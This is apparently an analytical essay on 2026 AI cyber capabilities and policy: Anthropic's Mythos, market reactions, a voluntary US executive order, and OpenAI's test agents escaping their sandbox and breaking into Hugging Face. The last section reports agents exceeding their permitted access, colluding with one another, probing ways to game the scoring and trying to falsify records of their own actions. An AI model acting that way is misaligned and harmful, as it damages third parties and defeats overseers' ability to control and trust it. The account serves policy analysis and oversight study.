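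Fort had stronger evidence from real software. Replying to the essay, he wrote that Mythos had found one flaw in curl, a heavily tested program for transferring data, and that AISLE's system found six more after Mythos had finished. This respectable result suggests that the software built around a model can matter as much as the model. But it comes from a competitor and still provides little evidence about exploits.

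*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, seems to me about right in treating the advance as significant but part of a trend that was already rising, with a notable jump when Opus 4.6 came out in February. This makes the danger less exclusive to Anthropic and therefore harder to contain. If other companies can soon build something similar, withholding one model gives defenders some time and little else, which is roughly what Anthropic had promised.

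### The charge of fear-based marketing

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused Anthropic of selling through fear. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports that he compared the company to someone who builds a bomb, threatens to drop it on your head and then offers you a shelter for $100 million, "but only if we pick you as a customer". He granted that some of the safety concerns were real, but objected that fear is an effective way to justify leaving AI in the hands of a few people who consider themselves trustworthy.

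Altman's comparison is unfair about the money, because Anthropic was giving away the $100 million in credits. It is fairer about control, because Anthropic alone decided who could prepare for the danger, and a bank that was not on the list had reason to worry about one that was. That would be true even if the warning were entirely sincere. Altman is not a neutral judge, though. His company competes for the same customers, had warned in February that its own GPT-5.3-Codex was highly capable at cybersecurity tasks, and had become famous by holding back GPT-2.

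Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, raised a different concern, that this kind of talk makes the public feel powerless. People who believe that only an AI company can understand or contain its products may be less likely to demand a say in them. Glasswing did little to counter that impression, since ordinary people's only role in it was to install software updates. The BBC covered the wider dispute on April 29 in *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them*, in which Khlaaf saw "a lot of cracks" in the idea that Mythos was too powerful to release.

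Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) appeared three days after the announcement but discusses the system card for OpenAI's GPT-4, which gave an alarming account of the model without mentioning the prompts and help that people had given it. Companies publish system cards voluntarily, and the essay suggests that a frightening one is better advertising than any they could buy. Anthropic was more open about the conditions of its Firefox test, though it disclosed them where few journalists would look.

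In August, Dario Amodei responded to a related complaint that warnings from AI leaders had turned the public against the technology. In remarks that Willison (2026) reposted, Amodei agreed that the public has a negative view of AI but attributed it mainly to a long-standing distrust of companies, governments and the technology industry. He rejected the suggestion that Anthropic should run a "glitzy marketing campaign". His response does not answer Altman's point about sales to organisations, because a warning that makes voters dislike AI can still persuade a company's security chief to buy it.

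Anthropic's defenders argue more directly that a company looking for money would have sold the model. Rob Wiblin's estimate of the lost revenue was unsourced, but Anthropic probably did give up some revenue, because customers would presumably have paid for the best programming model available. The loss may be smaller than it first appears, though. The leaked draft had described the model as expensive to run and not ready for general release, so Anthropic might not have been able to offer it to the public in April anyway.

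The wait was also short. In April Anthropic said it eventually aimed to release "Mythos-class models at scale" safely, once it had better safeguards. By June it was selling Claude Fable 5 to everyone. ForkLog reports that Fable 5 shared its underlying architecture with Mythos Preview's successor, Claude Mythos 5, which remained restricted and lacked some of the standard safety limits. mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos* lists Fable 5.1 as released on September 1 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 40% of the price for Glasswing participants. Fable 5.1 refuses high-risk cybersecurity requests or passes them to a weaker model. In October Anthropic let security professionals apply for access with fewer restrictions.

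Anthropic therefore gave up about two months of public sales, and it still does not sell the most dangerous abilities to people it has not vetted. The lost sales are some evidence of sincerity, but Anthropic gave up much less than it would have by forgoing the model.

### Security shares from February to May

Investors had begun to worry about Anthropic before they heard of Mythos. On February 20 the company launched Claude Code Security, a tool that scans software for flaws, without suggesting that it was too dangerous to sell. Benzinga's *Cybersecurity Stocks Are Cratering On AI Threat* (2026) reported that security shares began falling within minutes. The table shows what happened to the two largest security specialists among the Glasswing partners.

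| Date in 2026 | News | CrowdStrike | Palo Alto Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 20–24 | Anthropic launches an ordinary security tool | Down nearly 17% | Down 8.6% |
| March 27 | The Mythos leak | Down 7% | Down 6% |
| After the April 7 announcement | Both named as Glasswing partners | Up 6.2% | Up nearly 5% |
| April 9 | Software shares fall | Down 7.5% | Down 3.9% |
| Month of May | Security shares rally | Up 64% | Up 57% |

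The figures for the leak and the announcement come from Webull's *Anthropic Locks Down Claude Mythos Over Hack Risk*. Some of the fall in March was unrelated to Anthropic, because the wider market also dropped sharply that day on geopolitical news. Barchart's *Why Tenable (TENB) Shares Are Falling Today* attributes an 8.5% fall in Tenable's shares to investors' fear that the model might reduce demand for traditional security services. Tenable specialises in vulnerability management, which means finding known flaws in a customer's systems and deciding which to repair first. Mythos was supposed to be good at similar work.

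Analysts at the investment bank Stephens drew the opposite conclusion from the same leak. They thought a model like Mythos might increase threats and so leave customers needing as much security as before (Kumaresan, 2026, *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble*).

The rise in partners' share prices after April 7 suggests that investors liked seeing a security company on Anthropic's list, but the gains didn't last. On April 9, Reuters' *US software stocks fall as Anthropic’s new AI model revives disruption fears* (2026) reported a 3.1% drop in the main index of American software shares. By the closing prices in CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration*, CrowdStrike lost more than it had gained on the announcement, and Zscaler, which was not a named partner, fell 11.4%. The broader market rose that day, so the cause was specific to software, but Mythos was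 only part of it. Catenaa's *US Software Stocks Tumbled After Anthropic Held Mythos* notes that a broker had downgraded Zscaler, Meta had unveiled a new model, and Anthropic had launched tools for building AI agents.

Fear of hackers does not easily explain why shares in human-resources and tax software companies fell. Investors apparently treated the announcement as a sign of capability. If Anthropic could build a model this good at understanding code, it might soon offer a cheaper substitute for many other companies' products. On this reading, the danger hardly mattered to investors, which fits the February sell-off, when there was no alarm.

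Opinion then shifted towards Stephens's view. On April 21, shares in the vulnerability-management firms Tenable, Qualys and Rapid7 jumped. StockStory's *Tenable, Qualys, and Rapid7 Stocks Trade Up, What You Need To Know* (2026) attributes the jump to a KeyBanc survey in which companies' technology chiefs expected Mythos to increase their security budgets within a year.

By the end of May, a fund that tracks the security sector had risen 37% in a month. Advisor Perspectives' *AI Fuels $280 Billion Rally, Earnings Test Looms* (2026) quotes Jordan Klein of Mizuho Securities, who thought investors had realised that Mythos "actually could create more demand for security". The rally had other causes, including strong results from the security company Fortinet and investors' general enthusiasm for anything they considered an AI winner.

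It also left many companies behind. More than a third of the fund's 30 holdings were down for the year, and Rapid7 and Zscaler were among the worst, with losses of between 36% and 46%. Investors favoured large companies that could sell a customer everything in one package. Zscaler had lost 32% in one day after a disappointing revenue forecast, and one analyst noted that it had no product for managing the identities of AI agents. Alarm about hacking evidently does not raise the share price of every security company, particularly one whose work the same AI might do.

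None of these reports is an event study, and several large pieces of news often arrived in the same week. The reversals are still informative, because investors with the same facts about Mythos first drove down the share prices of security companies, expecting it to hurt them, and later bid up the largest ones, expecting them to benefit.

### Who received the money

Security executives were sure that Mythos was helping them. Constellation Research's *Cybersecurity vendors ride Mythos-inspired spending wave* quotes Nikesh Arora, chief executive of Palo Alto Networks, as saying that he had tried for eight years to interest other chief executives in cybersecurity and that "Dario did a phenomenal job by having Mythos". George Kurtz of CrowdStrike mentioned the model eleven times on one earnings call and said it had increased the company's recurring revenue.

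This is better evidence of protective demand than anything in the earlier AI cases, because sellers described why customers came to them and KeyBanc asked buyers directly. But executives like to tell investors their market is growing. By the time of these calls, OpenAI's agents had also broken into the AI company Hugging Face, which gave customers a second reason to worry. SentinelOne's finance chief cautioned that changes in security budgets would take several quarters or years to show up.

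Mostly other companies profited from the alarm Anthropic raised, though Anthropic stood to gain too. On April 23 CrowdStrike (2026) launched Project QuiltWorks, a coalition to find and repair the flaws that frontier models were uncovering. It runs on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so both developers can expect to earn something when a company worried about these flaws hires CrowdStrike. OpenAI also joined as a partner, despite Altman's remarks about bomb shelters.

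Anthropic's own growth is harder to attribute to the warning. Around the time of the April sell-off, Catenaa reported comments by the investor Michael Burry that Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen from $9 billion to $30 billion. That increase had already happened, so an announcement made the same week cannot explain it. Burry attributed it to Anthropic offering businesses an easier, cheaper and more intuitive product. The announcement may have helped Anthropic sell its other models that spring, when few customers could get Mythos Preview. From June, though, Fable 5 gave businesses a reason to spend more, whether or not the warning had impressed them.

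## How the alarm over Mythos became a voluntary order

On April 7, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of America's largest banks to the Treasury. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that they wanted the banks to know about the risks from Mythos and similar models and to take precautions. The executives were already in Washington for a board meeting. OODA Loop's *Powell, Bessent discussed Anthropic’s Mythos AI cyber threat with major U.S. banks* adds that Jamie Dimon of JPMorganChase was the only major bank chief who couldn't attend. His bank was already due to get the model as a Glasswing partner.

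Bessent and Powell had authority over banks but none over the release of AI models, so they could offer little that day beyond advice to prepare. Their advice was also an extraordinary endorsement of Anthropic's technology. Federal agencies and companies in many industries then scrambled to get access to Mythos, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. Eight weeks after the meeting, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models, but developers could ignore it without penalty.

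### From drug approval to a cancelled signing

At the start of May the administration was considering several plans. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported on May 4 that one would require the Pentagon to test the models that federal, state and local governments use. Two days later Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, suggested a much stronger plan in an interview. He said the White House was studying an order under which models that could create vulnerabilities would be "released to the wild after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Claims Journal's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

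The Food and Drug Administration can keep a medicine off the market until its maker shows that it is safe and effective. A similar system for AI would have been binding and severe. Technology companies and other White House officials objected, and the draft order that leaked later in May only invited developers to show the government their models before release.

The White House planned a signing ceremony for May 21 and invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft. It canceled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) recount in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that David Sacks had telephoned Trump that morning, "unbeknownst to anybody", as one official put it. Sacks had left his post as the president's AI adviser in March but still co-chaired a presidential advisory council. He reportedly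 warned that a voluntary review could turn into a licensing system and give China the lead.

Trump signed a revised version on June 2. A comparison of the three proposals shows that the largest retreat came before the cancelled ceremony.

| | Hassett's idea, May 6 | Leaked draft, May | Signed order, June 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers take part? | Apparently yes | No | No |
| Government's early access | Until proven safe | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
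| New power to stop a release? | Apparently yes | No | No |
| Is the Commerce Secretary consulted? | Not specified | No | Yes |

The last two columns otherwise match closely. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, lists the shorter review and the Commerce Secretary's role as the two notable changes.

### What the order requires and what it leaves to developers

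The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), defines a "covered frontier model" only by a test that did not yet exist. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA (the government's civilian cybersecurity agency) had 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how good models are at cyber operations. They also had to choose the score above which a model is covered. The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

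A developer may ask whether a model it is building will be covered. If it will be, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. It may also work with officials to choose those partners. A company could take part while giving officials much less than 30 days. The period ends when the partners get the model, not at public release as many summaries say, so the public might wait considerably longer.

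The order does not explain what happens if a model looks dangerous. Officials could warn the developer, repair vulnerable software and try to influence which partners get access first. They could not use the order to delay the model's release, because it expressly does not authorise mandatory licences or clearance for new models.

Sacks praised the final version, saying it "expressly forbids" a new licensing scheme, according to *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), from the conservative site NewsBusters. That overstates the protection, because the clause only prevents officials from treating this part of the order as permission to create a licence. Another clause preserves every power agencies already have under other laws.

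The order's firm instructions were mostly for the government itself. Agencies had 30 days to act on defending their own networks, and CISA had to issue binding directives on civilian systems. The Treasury had to form a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes.

CISA also had to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". So part of the government's response to an alarming product was to support protective demand by helping more organisations get similar products. It is unclear how much money this will bring developers, since the order provides no new funding.

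### Why the administration settled for a voluntary order

The cancelled signing is the best evidence that lobbying mattered. After the delay, the review period fell from 90 days to 30. According to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, industry representatives had complained that the longer period would slow product releases. Some had wanted only 14 days. CSIS concludes that leading technology executives hold "an astonishing sway" over the executive branch.

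Sacks's call cannot explain why the order was voluntary, because the draft he objected to was also voluntary and contained the same clause about licensing. The industry was not united against the draft either, since several executives were on their way to the ceremony. Lobbying may have stopped Hassett's idea earlier in the month, but the evidence for that is weaker. CSIS reports that both the industry and White House officials opposed the idea, but does not show whose opposition mattered more.

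Trump himself blamed competition with China, telling reporters that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). The concern has some merit. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out that developers had recently released six models in three months, so a company that waited 90 days might launch a model its competitors had already overtaken. Still, Trump accepted early access in principle twelve days later. One source gave reporters a simpler explanation for his objection, which was that he "just hates regulation".

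Another explanation is that what Kingdon calls a policy window opened before anyone had an agreed alternative ready. Bessent reportedly wanted the order signed, while Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters asked for mandatory testing. The obvious agency to run a stricter system was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department unit that already tested frontier models. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) reports that CAISI announced new testing agreements and then had to take the announcement down while the White House worked on the order. The final text does not mention CAISI.

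The administration may also have lacked the legal power to do more. In SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*, Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck argues that a voluntary review was the most a president could create without Congress, because existing national-security laws offer "no obvious basis for compelled model submission". This is a good reason to doubt that an executive order could have created Hassett's full system, but a weaker reason for making everything voluntary, since President Biden's 2023 order had placed some requirements on AI and cloud companies.

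Finally, officials saw Mythos as a problem of cyber defence. If the danger is that foreign hackers will find flaws before defenders do, the natural remedies are faster repairs and early access for defenders, and a company that wants to co-operate looks like an ally. Bessent and Powell had taken this approach with the banks on the first day. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service, which advises American legislators, describes the order as continuing a shift from AI safety, such as giving systems human values, to protection against threats such as cyberattacks.

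This last explanation best accounts for what the order contains and also fits the threat framing that Boin and colleagues described. Disagreement and legal doubts help explain why nothing stricter was available, while lobbying probably explains the delay and the lost 60 days.

### Was early access worth having?

Frazier and Rozenshtein defended the order. Officials who see a model before release can find and repair some of the flaws it would expose. Without an order, the two argued, the government would still get access, but through back channels and on terms that changed from case to case. Frazier was partly defending his own idea, since he had co-written a proposal for a similar review. The order also brought in the NSA, which knows far more about breaking into computers than most agencies do.

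CSIS doubted that the order would change much. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let CAISI test models before release, so the order mainly extended an existing practice to more agencies. It also let developers decide whether to take part and, afterwards, whether to release the model.

A separate objection is that early access is not a safety review. Tech Policy Press' *Trump abandons FDA for AI proposal* argues that when the NSA evaluates a model in secret before its commercial release, the agency learns what the model can do but the public does not. The threshold also covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but very good at helping someone make a biological weapon would presumably fall outside it.

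Developers had reasons to co-operate with the voluntary order. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a note from the law firm Skadden, warned that companies that stayed out might be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming trusted partners.

### The directive against Anthropic

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department directing it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including those on its own staff. Anthropic turned both models off for all customers to be sure of complying. The government did not publish the directive. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) found the government's use of export-control law plausible but the facts unclear.

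Anthropic called the US order limiting foreign access to its top models a probable misunderstanding. The company argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. Officials later worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security and allowed them back on the market.

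The government imposed this binding restriction through export controls, a power it already had. Export controls served as a crude substitute for the licensing power that nuclear regulators used after Three Mile Island, at least for a model with foreign users.

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. Instead it began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and Sam Altman said publicly that this was "at the request of the US government". Combs (2026) reported the agreement the next day in *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*. The administration then approved a broad release, which followed on July 9, about two weeks later than planned.

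*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an essay from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that these events made the review voluntary "in name only". OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor's best models offline, so refusing would have looked risky. The essay has no direct evidence of OpenAI's reasoning, but the inference is sensible. It concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It mainly objects that a president can exercise this power in secret, without clear rules or court review, and could use it to punish a company he dislikes.

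Officials had not yet finished the framework and acted through an export-control directive and an informal request, so neither episode shows the order working as written. A voluntary commitment may still be hard to refuse if the government can impose something worse.

### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The White House announced on August 3 that it had completed the framework by the deadline. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. The order requires classifying the benchmark but not the framework, and outsiders had expected to see the framework. "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to ...", an official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

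Several more companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, reviewed the framework in Washington the next day. By then OpenAI had confirmed that its models had hacked Hugging Face. Participation remained voluntary, and Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

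Secrecy gives the largest developers an advantage, because a small company cannot easily prepare for rules it has not read. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published, and that open-source developers had mostly missed the preview. This advantage is closer to the regulatory capture that Anthropic's critics had predicted, though the White House chose the secrecy and nobody has shown that Anthropic asked for it.

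*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October. Without it, outsiders cannot judge whether officials have reviewed the right models or whether a developer has ignored their advice.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain responded to Mythos mainly by testing it. The AI Security Institute also relies on developers' voluntary co-operation, but Levi and colleagues consider its role more institutionalised than the American one. Even so, a decision in Washington could end Britain's access overnight, as happened when the June directive cut off the British testers along with other foreigners.

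The European Union's AI Act has imposed binding duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, with significant penalties for breaking them. These duties predate Mythos, so they are not evidence that the alarm produced regulation. Germany's decision on June 8 to create its own AI security institute may not be evidence of that either. LawAI, a legal research institute, traces the decision to a commitment Germany made in Seoul in 2024, although the timing suggests a reaction to Mythos.

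It was unclear in August whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner under the American framework. When Axios asked, the European Union declined to comment and Britain did not reply (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

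## The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models

The White House framework is for models that a developer is preparing to release. In July 2026, while officials were still writing it, a model that OpenAI never intended to release led an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, inside what it thought was a closed environment. Nobody had told the models to leave that environment or attack another company. Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion and announced it before OpenAI realised what its models had done.

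### What the models did and took

The test, called ExploitGym, has 898 exercises in which a model attacks a piece of software and retrieves a hidden code to prove that it succeeded. OpenAI wanted to know the most the models could do, so it switched off its usual safety filters. It ran the models on isolated virtual computers and started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone.

Some of the exercises may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them, and those made up 93% of the exercises the agents discussed with one another. Stuck agents found a way to leave messages for other agents, and then a way onto the internet. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged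 more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI first explained the attack as an attempt to copy the test's solutions from Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found that the models were mainly looking for clues about how the scoring worked. Within hours, the models had worked out how to generate the correct codes without solving anything. But they had also read the research paper on ExploitGym, and their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to reject codes obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how the codes were obtained, so the attack could not have improved the models' scores.

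Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) counted more than 17,000 recorded events. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, collected login details for other internal systems and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied private test material, including a file from one user's account. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site. Other organisations download those files, so a corrupted one could have spread the damage widely.

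The agents also used four accounts on other services and gained administrator control of a group of machines in OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

### Who found out first

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | An alert leads OpenAI staff to similar activity, and they let the test continue |
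| July 5–7 | OpenAI makes repairs after an outage the agents caused, then resumes testing |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing whose models were responsible |
| July 19–20 | A new alert leads OpenAI to discover its role |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces its role |
| August 26 | OpenAI and the outside reviewers publish their reports |

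OpenAI discovered its role almost by accident. Its investigators found stolen login details, asked Hugging Face to cancel them, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

The two documents that OpenAI published on August 26 describe the earlier warnings slightly differently. The blog post says that some of them "should have triggered an earlier response", while the technical report says "could have".

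In the GPT-2 and Mythos cases, the developer found the danger itself, and Mythos's developer had a plan for dealing with it before the official announcement. In this case, Hugging Face suffered the harm and described it first, and OpenAI had about a day to prepare its own explanation. The break-in therefore fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event better than any of the earlier AI cases. It is also hard to believe that OpenAI staged the break-in, since it made the company look careless and exposed it to lawsuits.

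OpenAI regained some control over disclosure afterwards. It chose when to release further details, presented some of them at a security conference on August 5, and set the terms of the outside review.

### How the accounts changed

Hugging Face did not know in its first announcement which model had attacked it, but it recognised an attack that the industry had long predicted, by AI agents working without human direction. It also drew a lesson that suited its business. Commercial models had refused to help analyse the attack, because their safety filters could not tell an investigator from a hacker. Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2 instead, a model that anyone can download and run, and it advised other defenders to have such a model ready. This is sensible advice from a company whose business is distributing downloadable models. (It added that it was not arguing against safety measures on commercial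 ones.)

OpenAI's first post, on July 21, had the headline "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation", which leaves out who attacked whom. In the post, OpenAI (2026) took responsibility and admitted that it needed better controls. But it also called the break-in "an unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities". It cited British government tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, its new flagship model, and wrote that the incident implied these "theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings". The post ended by encouraging defenders to apply for access to OpenAI's models. Anthropic had made the same argument to defenders in its espionage report, but about an attack by somebody else.

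The post attributed the break-in partly to "an even more capable pre-release model", which sounds like an upcoming product. A week later, OpenAI clarified that the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release.

By August 26, the emphasis had moved from capability to failure. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that it "should never have occurred". Its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around restrictions, which may have taught them to do it again. OpenAI was already monitoring the written reasoning of many models in training, but not during these tests. It estimated that the monitoring system in use by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, though by then OpenAI knew from the investigation what to look for. It also found that the model was over a hundred times less likely to attack its surroundings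 when it ran with the instructions and controls that ChatGPT customers get. That is reassuring about ChatGPT, but it also means OpenAI had effective precautions and did not use them in its most dangerous tests.

The outside reviewers came from METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study risks from advanced AI. They worked unpaid at OpenAI's offices for six days and received more than a thousand complete transcripts. Their most worrying finding was that many agents joined the attack because it might help the others, even though they wrote that it was unethical or outside their task. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack quickly took part, although a few refused. Agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. They succeeded in about 7% of the transcripts, but only in small, easily noticed trials.

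Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the reviewers to concentrate on the week of July 7 to July 13. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report, though the reviewers stated that it had removed nothing else important without their saying so. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage and the quality of the company's response. The review is strong evidence about what the agents did that week, but it provides very little evidence about whether OpenAI was negligent.

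### Proof of skill and proof of poor control

People concluded from the break-in that OpenAI's models were extremely good at hacking and that OpenAI could not control them. Both conclusions are well supported. A weak model could not have broken into Hugging Face, even with poor monitoring, and OpenAI staff had let the tests continue after an alert in June.

The best evidence of the agent's skill comes from the victim, Hugging Face. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, wrote that the company had suspected a leading AI laboratory "given the sophistication of the agent", according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. Hugging Face suspected this before OpenAI confessed, so OpenAI's publicity cannot explain the suspicion. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) reports that the company whose software the agents had exploited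 inside OpenAI also credited OpenAI with finding eight flaws.

The incident does not show that an ordinary criminal could do the same with one cheap subscription, though. The attack used an unusual amount of computing power. Hundreds of agents worked on it together, and OpenAI found that the ones responsible had used an extremely large amount of reasoning. Some of the login details they used were already exposed on the internet.

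Security professionals mostly treated the break-in as a sign of attacks to come. On July 27 the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) called it the first publicly documented autonomous AI attack. Hundreds of corporate security chiefs reviewed the industry group's advice for organisations that run AI agents. This response was voluntary but much faster than anything from a legislature.

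State attorneys general focused more on poor control. *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (Iowa Attorney General, 2026) accuses the company of having "so badly managed a security test" that its tool attacked another company. In a 2026 statement, Alabama Attorney General Steve Marshall called the incident an "AI lab leak".

But prosecutors also needed the models to be good at hacking, because an incompetent model that escaped would hardly threaten the people of Iowa. Bird called the model a "powerful tool" in the same statement. In its apology, OpenAI admitted that it had underestimated its system's cyber capabilities in the real world, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Alabama subpoenas OpenAI over alleged data breach* (2026). A regulator can take that as a confession of carelessness and an investor as news that the technology is better than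 OpenAI thought.

### Subpoenas, a Senate hearing and a lawsuit

American officials had asked for access to Mythos after it was announced, but after the Hugging Face break-in they asked OpenAI for documents. Bird and 14 other Republican state attorneys general wrote to the company on August 3. Their letter, which was not a court order, demanded that OpenAI preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and stop the tests that had led to the attack until it could show that it could run them safely.

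Alabama went further and announced a subpoena on August 24. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* reports that one of its 16 requests was for the name of every employee who had ever raised a safety concern about any model test. The subpoena cites only the state's law on deceptive trade practices. That law is an awkward fit for a case in which one technology company's software broke into another's systems, but Marshall already had the power to use it. California's attorney general also announced an investigation.

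Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, gave OpenAI until October 1 to answer 16 questions, and said the company had been reckless to continue testing after noticing the behaviour (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). Senators from both parties sent inquiries (ABC News, 2026, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*).

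Hawley then chaired a hearing on September 30. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that Sam Altman declined an invitation to testify. Hawley argued that developers should pay for the damage their systems cause. The senators disagreed about whether slowing AI development would give China the lead, a worry Trump had cited when he delayed the executive order in May.

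Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) said that somebody had alerted the FBI well before OpenAI noticed the attack. The FBI declined to comment to Fox Business.

A criminal case against OpenAI would be difficult because the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, largely covers people who gain access knowingly or intentionally, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the break-in. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) treats it as an open question whether the act reaches a company whose agent acted on its own. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, told KQED that the same intrusion by a foreign state would eventually lead to an indictment or sanctions.

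Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a private group, sued OpenAI on September 29 under California's computer-access law. The group wants a court order barring the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and is not asking for damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

By early October these efforts had produced no new binding rule, perhaps partly because the victim was not very angry. Birkland expects victims to organise, but Delangue thanked OpenAI, said he saw no malicious intent and supplied a friendly quotation for its first post. OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to its restricted cybersecurity models. Delangue did want the law changed to require companies to publish records of what their engineers asked for and what the agents did.

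### Why the reporting laws did not clearly apply

California's SB 53 gives the largest developers 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it, or less if people are in imminent danger. In August an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told state legislators that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Nobody had died or been injured, the damage was far from catastrophic, and the models were being tested, a situation the law largely excludes. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* notes that a report would in any case have gone to the state, not the public. The reports are exempt from California's public-records law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm.

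A duty to report the break-in itself would have achieved little. OpenAI discovered its role on July 20, so its report would have been due on August 4, two weeks after it had made the news public. A duty to report the agents' escape onto the internet in late May could have been much more useful, because that report would have reached the state in the first half of June, about a month before the attack.

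Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. It would also have required yearly outside audits. Wiener was running for Congress when he said this and had an interest in being proved right, but the argument about audits is good, because in 2026 outsiders could examine the incident only on terms that OpenAI accepted. OpenAI's leaders had opposed the 2024 bill, but after the break-in they called for a stronger SB 53.

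The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* argues that this duty begins only when a company puts a model on the market, which OpenAI never did with the prototype. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, reaches a similar conclusion, based on the act's exemption for testing before a model goes on sale.

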